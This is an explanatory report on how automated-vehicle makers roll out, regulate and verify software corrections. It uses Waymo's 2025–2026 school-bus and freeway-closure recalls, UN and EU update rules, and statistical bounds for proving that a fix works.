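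If a release goes wrong, the company usually returns to the previous version, which is called rollback. This also brings back the defect that the release was meant to correct, so the company has to restore any temporary restrictions at the same time. Rollback works only if the old software still runs. If the new release converted the shuttle's stored maps to a format that the old version can't read, the company can't roll back.

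### UN Regulation No. 156

UN Regulation No. 156 makes much of this control compulsory in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The manufacturer needs a software update management system, a set of documented processes that an approval authority or its technical service audits. A certificate for the system lasts up to three years. The processes must identify every software version, find the vehicles that need an update, confirm that the update is compatible with their configuration, and determine which other systems depend on the software being changed.

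The vehicle must also accept only authentic updates, and install them only when it has enough power and can do so safely. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must restore the previous version or go into a safe state. This protects against a failed installation, but not against an update that installs correctly and makes the vehicle drive badly.

Each regulation that covers a software-controlled system can have its own software identification number, or RXSWIN, where X is the regulation's number. The number for automated lane keeping, under Regulation No. 157, is R157SWIN. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval. The manufacturer changes the number when a software change leads to an extended or new type approval, but not for every release. Two cars with the same number may therefore run different versions, so a crash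 investigator also needs the exact version.

Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record three things:

- whether the update affects a type-approved system or the values on which its approval rests
- whether it adds, changes or enables functions that were not there at approval
- whether it affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation

If the change affects an approval, the manufacturer takes it to the authority, which decides whether the existing approval covers the change, needs an extension or must be replaced. The manufacturer would clearly have to involve the authority to raise the shuttle's top speed from 40 to 60 km/h. Reserving processor time, so that the shuttle brakes as its approval documents already describe, might need only a recorded assessment.

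A retrained pedestrian detector is a harder case. Its function is nominally the same, but the shuttle may now respond differently to thousands of scenes, and some responses may be worse. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether an extension is necessary, and it has an interest in concluding that it is not, because an extension takes time and money. An authority that audits the processes may not review that judgement until long after the update is on the road.

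### Correction and safeguards in the EU

The EU's Regulation 2018/858 is the general law on approving cars and monitoring them after sale. If a vehicle does not conform to the rules, the manufacturer must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and must inform the authority that granted the approval. If the vehicle presents a serious risk, the manufacturer must also give the authorities details of the risk and of the steps it is taking in response. The regulation says "immediately" rather than setting a limit like the American five working days, which is stricter as written but harder to enforce.

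Member states' market surveillance authorities must carry out their own checks on vehicles already on sale. Each year they must do at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the country in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country with 400,000 new registrations must do at least ten tests across all makes and subjects, from exhaust fumes to brakes. Few of these tests are likely to cover driving software, so the authorities will depend heavily on the manufacturers' own reports.

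The safeguard procedure lets a country act against a dangerous vehicle that another country has approved. Suppose Germany approved the shuttle, and Spain's authority finds that it poses a serious risk in heavy rain. Spain must require the manufacturer to correct the defect without delay. If the manufacturer fails to, or the danger is urgent, Spain can stop further sales and registrations or order a recall within its own territory. It must tell the Commission and the other member states. If they disagree about the measure, the Commission decides, and its decision can extend the measure to the whole EU.

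Member states set penalties, and the Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle if no member state has already penalised the same breach. The maximum fine for a fleet of 1,000 non-compliant shuttles is therefore €30 million.

### Before the remedy is ready

The days between finding a defect and correcting it are often the most dangerous, because the company knows that another crash may be coming. It can ground the fleet, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) so that the vehicles avoid the conditions that trigger the defect. For the shuttle, commands from the company's servers could forbid map downloads while driving and send the shuttles back to the depot when heavy rain is forecast, without new software in the vehicle. Waymo narrowed its ODD in April 2026, on the same day that one of its cars drove into floodwater, to exclude more conditions with a high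 risk of flooded fast roads. It was still developing the final remedy at the time, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

A restriction works only to the extent that the company understands what triggers the defect. Restrictions also tend to become permanent once the urgency has passed. They are much easier to apply to a company's own fleet than to private cars, whose owners may be halfway through a journey in the rain.

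American law recognises temporary measures in a narrow setting, the rental of recalled cars. A large car rental company may not rent out a recalled car until it has been repaired. If no remedy is available yet, the company may rent out the car after making a temporary alteration that the recall notice specifies and that eliminates the risk. Once the permanent remedy is available, the company must stop renting out the car until it has received that remedy.

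If a company does not act by itself, the authorities' powers differ widely. NHTSA can order a recall and seek civil penalties from a company that fails to report a defect, but it has no general driving permit to suspend. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or revoke a company's permits, as happened to Cruise in 2023. Officials whose only option is suspension may hesitate to use it over a moderate problem. The rules as revised in 2026 also let the department limit the size of a fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Police officers in California previously had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but since July 2026 they can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company.

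Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives the government a similar range of powers. The government can change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. It can also issue a compliance notice setting out what the company must put right, require the company to make amends to people who suffered from a breach, or impose a fine. These powers will have no practical effect until the full system starts.

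### Fast correction or careful revalidation?

A known defect can hurt someone every day it stays on the road, which is a strong reason to release a correction as soon as it seems to work. But an update changes every vehicle at once, which is a reason to wait, because a bad update can replace a rare problem the company understands with a common and unfamiliar one.

Some rough arithmetic helps to show when each side is right. Let *r* be the rate of dangerous events from the old defect per million kilometres, *K* the distance the fleet drives each day in millions of kilometres, and *D* the number of extra days of testing. Waiting then costs *rKD* events. Let *p* be the probability that those tests would have caught a serious new fault, *s* the rate of dangerous events from that fault, and *T* the number of days it would take to discover and remove it on the road. Skipping the tests costs *psKT*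 events on average. If the events are equally severe, the company should release early when:

*rD* < *ps**T* is false, that is, when *rD* > *psT*

The distance cancels out, so a large fleet faces the same choice as a small one, only with more people at risk.

Suppose the shuttles drive 200,000 km a day, the old defect causes one dangerous event per million kilometres, and the extra tests take ten days. Waiting for the tests would lead to two events on average. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the tests would catch a new fault, which would cause five events per million kilometres and take 30 days to remove. Skipping the tests would then lead to three events on average, so the company should wait. If the old defect caused events ten times as often, waiting would lead to 20, and the company should release the correction now.

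Restricting operation while a fix is tested matters more than the arguments for either faster release or longer testing. If keeping the shuttles out of heavy rain prevents 80% of the events, the number expected during ten days of testing falls from two to 0.4, and there is little reason to hurry. Staged release reduces the risk from the fix itself, because a new fault reaches fewer vehicles before someone notices it.

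The weak point is *p*, because nobody knows the chance that another test would find a new fault. A company under pressure to reopen its service can easily persuade itself that this chance is small. Its own history is the best check. If three of its last 30 urgent updates needed a second correction, 10% is a sensible starting estimate for *p*, however confident the engineers are about the latest update.

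In the United States, companies can update their software without federal approval. Waymo started installing a correction nine days after a crash, but a company could release a careless correction just as quickly. Under type approval, a correction that needs an extension has to wait for the authority. The authority may catch a mistake, but the old defect stays in place for longer. That delay is easier to justify if the vehicles stay out of the dangerous conditions during the review.

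## How does anyone know that the correction worked?

By 17 November 2025, Waymo had installed corrected software in all 3,067 robotaxis it had recalled for driving past stopped school buses. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The progress reports that American law requires for recalls mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, and they don't show whether those vehicles drive any better.

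### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on and off. In Texas, drivers must stop for these signals and stay stopped. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a media report that one of its driverless cars in Atlanta had passed close to students getting off a bus, then driven past the extended stop arm (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

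Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way, and it would drive on to clear the path. The feature predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before.

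| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the defect, which Waymo deploys broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 8 km/h for a bus, then passes it |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause; NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The correction reaches every affected car |
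| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Submission date of the recall report |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all from before 15 November, and reported no collisions. When it announced the recall, the company said it believed the fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

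Austin's officials doubted it had. According to The Robot Report, they wrote that five of their 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured them of a software update. Those five may have involved cars still waiting for the correction, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. A week after the rollout, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had an appropriate fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations had continued after the recall.

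NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one later case, from 12 January 2026 in Austin. The driverless car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, in clear daylight. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

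In its query, NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The agency lists eight citations from Austin but keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March.

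### Most incidents came later, but was the rate lower?

A correction can reduce a problem considerably even if most incidents happen after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, while roughly 35 school weeks passed between the end of the rollout and NHTSA's query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 30 in the next 35. Then 60% of the incidents came after the correction, but the weekly rate fell by about 60%, from 2.2 to 0.9. If the fleet grew, the rate per car fell even more. Schools may also have checked their bus videos more carefully once the problem was in the news, which would increase the later count.

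Such a correction would still be inadequate, because cars would still pass stopped school buses almost every week. But the conclusion about the engineering would be different, since the team would have removed one cause and would have to look for others. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real figures, because it requires the confidential totals and the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus.

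Waymo's figure of no citations since March has the same weakness. A citation requires a camera, someone to review the video and police to issue the ticket. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had to correct its cars' behaviour at road closures several times in 2026. The first two rows of the table are based on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July. The other rows are based on press accounts of Waymo's November filing.

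| Waymo's response | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| April: restricts freeway driving, then improves how its operation handles known closures, after six cars drive past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | 18 May: seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May: restricts freeway driving again; 16 to 29 June: installs new software | 1 October to 6 November: eight closed-lane incidents |
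| 6 November: installs an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 9 November: three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| November: stops all freeway driving | Final remedy still in development |

The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo began to return its cars to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the update. The amended report describes the remedy but contains no test results. The school-bus report says only that Waymo deployed the correction "following successful validation".

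A day after the three incidents of 9 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide on 18 November.

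On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. The first covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but it had no final remedy when it filed and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The second covers junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

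Press reports differ on the size of the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The lower figure matches the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving, so the report probably repeated the older number. The difference of 617 is not necessarily the number of sixth-generation cars, because the June count also left out fifth-generation cars that could not use freeways, and the fleet may have grown since.

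### The same defect, an incomplete correction or a new one?

When a similar incident follows a correction, engineers need to know whether it has the same cause. If it does, the company's tests missed the failure they were supposed to find, and its other test results deserve less trust. If the correction removed one cause and left another, the company has to search for more causes of the same behaviour. If the later incident comes from an unrelated weakness, the first correction may be sound, and the company needs to correct the other weakness.

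Whether the correction worked also matters legally. NHTSA can challenge an inadequate remedy under the original recall, while a new defect requires a new report with its own deadline. A company has some incentive to describe a repeated failure as a new problem, because a second recall looks less embarrassing than admitting that the first one didn't work.

In the January school-bus case, the car stopped and stayed stopped until the agent replied, so the corrected part of the software apparently worked. The immediate cause was a wrong answer from a person, combined with a design that let the answer override an extended stop arm. The problem was new in its cause, but the car's behaviour matched the recalled defect, which NHTSA describes as one that could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. By that measure, the correction was incomplete.

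Describing the fault by the vehicle's behaviour is better for a recall, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever the cause. Engineers still need a description of the cause, since no improvement to the priority-vehicle feature would have corrected the agent's answer.

The freeway cases look more like repeated attempts to correct one weakness. In June, Waymo said that its cars failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November description of the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Both descriptions mention failures of recognition, so the June remedy was probably incomplete. But the November recall also covers sixth-generation systems, which the June recall did not. If some of the autumn incidents involved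 those cars, the June recall may also have been too narrow.

The traffic-control recall is more likely to concern a separate defect. The car must remember an officer's instruction after the officer disappears behind a lorry, which is a different task from recognising a row of cones.

### A remedy that depends on the driver

NHTSA is also examining a remedy for driver assistance. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and sent them an update with more warnings and checks. NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, after learning of at least 20 crashes in updated cars and running preliminary tests of its own. The agency was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The query was still open in 2025.

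It is harder to prove that a remedy works when it depends on drivers' attention. Waymo can replay an encounter with a bus and see whether the car moves. Tesla's update succeeds only if people watch the road more carefully, and drivers may respond to a new warning for a few weeks and then get used to it. The 20 crashes show that the update didn't prevent every crash, but nobody expected it to. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per kilometre with Autopilot active on similar roads before and after the update. It could also measure how long drivers look away and how often they ignore a warning.

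### What would count as proof

To prove that it has corrected the school-bus defect, a company should first replay the original event with both the old and the new software. The old version must drive off too early. If it stays stopped, the replay hasn't reproduced the defect, and a good result from the new version doesn't show that the correction worked.

A plain recording is useful only until the new software behaves differently. In the recording, the robotaxi drives away and the cars behind it follow. If the new version waits, those cars should stop, but the recorded ones would drive through it. The team therefore needs a simulation in which the bus and the other drivers respond to the robotaxi.

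The team should next test variations of the original scene, because a correction can work for one event and fail in similar ones. The team might combine two directions of approach, three road layouts, three light conditions, four positions of the children and two types of bus, which gives 144 scenes. It should also vary the conditions that caused the original error, for example by having the bus creep forward or a driver behind sound the horn. The tests should cover remote assistance too. Testers can deliberately send the answer "No" while the stop arm is out and check whether the car still waits.

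Regression tests check that the correction hasn't broken something else. The team must test whether the priority-vehicle feature still gets the car to make room for a fire engine, including one that approaches while the car is waiting for a school bus. The school-bus defect was itself a regression, since the August release changed behaviour that had been acceptable. A permanent set of tests with stopped school buses might have caught it before Waymo deployed the release widely.

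All these tests contain only situations that somebody thought of, so the company also needs evidence from normal service. The zero-event bound of 3/*N* works for encounters as well as kilometres. In an invented example, a fleet meets 300 stopped school buses per school day, and the old software illegally passed one in 500:

| Encounters without an illegal pass | School days needed | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
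|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 5 | 1 in 500 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 150,000 | 500 | 1 in 50,000 |

After one clean week, the company can't rule out that the correction made almost no difference. It needs ten school weeks to show a tenfold improvement and almost three school years to show a hundredfold one.

The bound also assumes that someone notices every illegal pass. If only one in four leads to a citation, 15,000 encounters without a citation support a rate below one in 1,250, not one in 5,000. Waymo would have to publish the number of encounters and the share of illegal passes that lead to citations before anyone could judge what its clean record since March proves.

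The freeway incidents also violate the assumption that events are independent. The 13 incidents of April and May happened on only three days. All the cars have similar software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next probably will too. A fleet that drives past the same ten closures 3,000 times without a mistake has therefore been tested on closer to ten cases than 3,000. A company should count distinct closures, with different cones, signs and lane layouts.

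A company that releases an urgent correction before it has all this evidence can decide in advance when to check the results and what to do if they are bad. For the school-bus correction, it might promise to review every encounter with a school bus for 50 school days and, once it confirms a first violation, to avoid school routes at pick-up time.

### Records detailed enough to judge a correction

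Evidence from service depends on the quality of its records. An August 2026 study by Salako and Muhammad showed the danger of logs that don't record which kind of error a safety monitor made. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the monitor meets its target. The method then gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim under any probability distribution that fits those beliefs.

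The study derives these worst-case bounds for logs with and without the type of error recorded, so comparing the two sets shows how much the missing detail affects the bounds.

An invented log in the study shows how similar the two types of error can look. The monitor intervenes unnecessarily when the car is travelling at 14.8 metres per second and is 22.4 metres from another road user. Two decisions later, the gap is 20.9 metres and the monitor lets the car continue when it should have intervened.

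A log of how autonomous cars respond to school buses could mislead an assessor if it counted unnecessary stops and illegal passes together. If a correction made the cars more cautious, unnecessary stops might rise from 10 to 40 while illegal passes fell from 20 to 2. The total would rise from 30 errors to 42, making a successful correction look like a failure.

Salako and Muhammad also require the right decision to be judged independently of the monitor's output. Austin's bus cameras provide something similar, because they record a passing robotaxi whether or not its software recognised the bus. But the cameras capture violations, and Waymo is most likely to know how often its cars stopped correctly, so an assessor would have to combine the two sets of records.

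Each claim in the study applies to one software version in narrow conditions, such as a signalised city junction on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second, so every release would start a new count. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier methods that let an assessor carry over some evidence from before a change, assuming the change was an improvement. For Waymo's August 2025 release, that assumption would have been wrong for school buses, and an assessor who relied on the earlier clean record would have missed the new danger.

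The method treats the monitor's decisions as independent, although consecutive decisions about the same road user are clearly related. The paper describes this assumption as approximate at best. The method also assumes that the labels in the log are correct, even those that depend on a simulation.

### The European Commission's proposals

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes that would connect these steps in the UN rules for automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, findings from monitoring would lead explicitly to corrective action and a review of the approval. Manufacturers would also need an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. These are candidate amendments to UN Regulation No. 185, the parallel global technical regulation and the guidance, and are not binding.

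The link to approval review matters because the incident may have disproved a claim on which the original safety case rests. Suppose an authority approved a robotaxi on the claim that it recognises closed lanes, and eight cars then drive into closed lanes. A software update corrects the cars, but the authority should also ask why the original evidence was wrong and whether other claims rest on the same kind of test. A useful review would need a question that can be answered from data, such as how many distinct closures the corrected cars have handled without a mistake.

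A recovery plan could specify, before an emergency, who can stop freeway trips, how cars already on a freeway should leave it, and what evidence is required before freeway trips resume.

The Commission also wants to divide responsibilities between the company that designs the system and the one that operates it. If different companies had written the software and employed the remote agent in the January incident in Austin, each could have said that the other needed to make the correction. The proposals should require at least one of the two companies to test the whole sequence, from the car's request to the agent's answer and the car's resulting action.

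In the same month, the United Kingdom pointed out that the UN texts have no provisions for reactivating a system after a fault is cleared. Waymo made that kind of decision in June 2026, when it sent its cars back onto freeways. A rule on reactivation could require the manufacturer to give the authority its replay results, regression tests and a plan for monitoring the first weeks of service.
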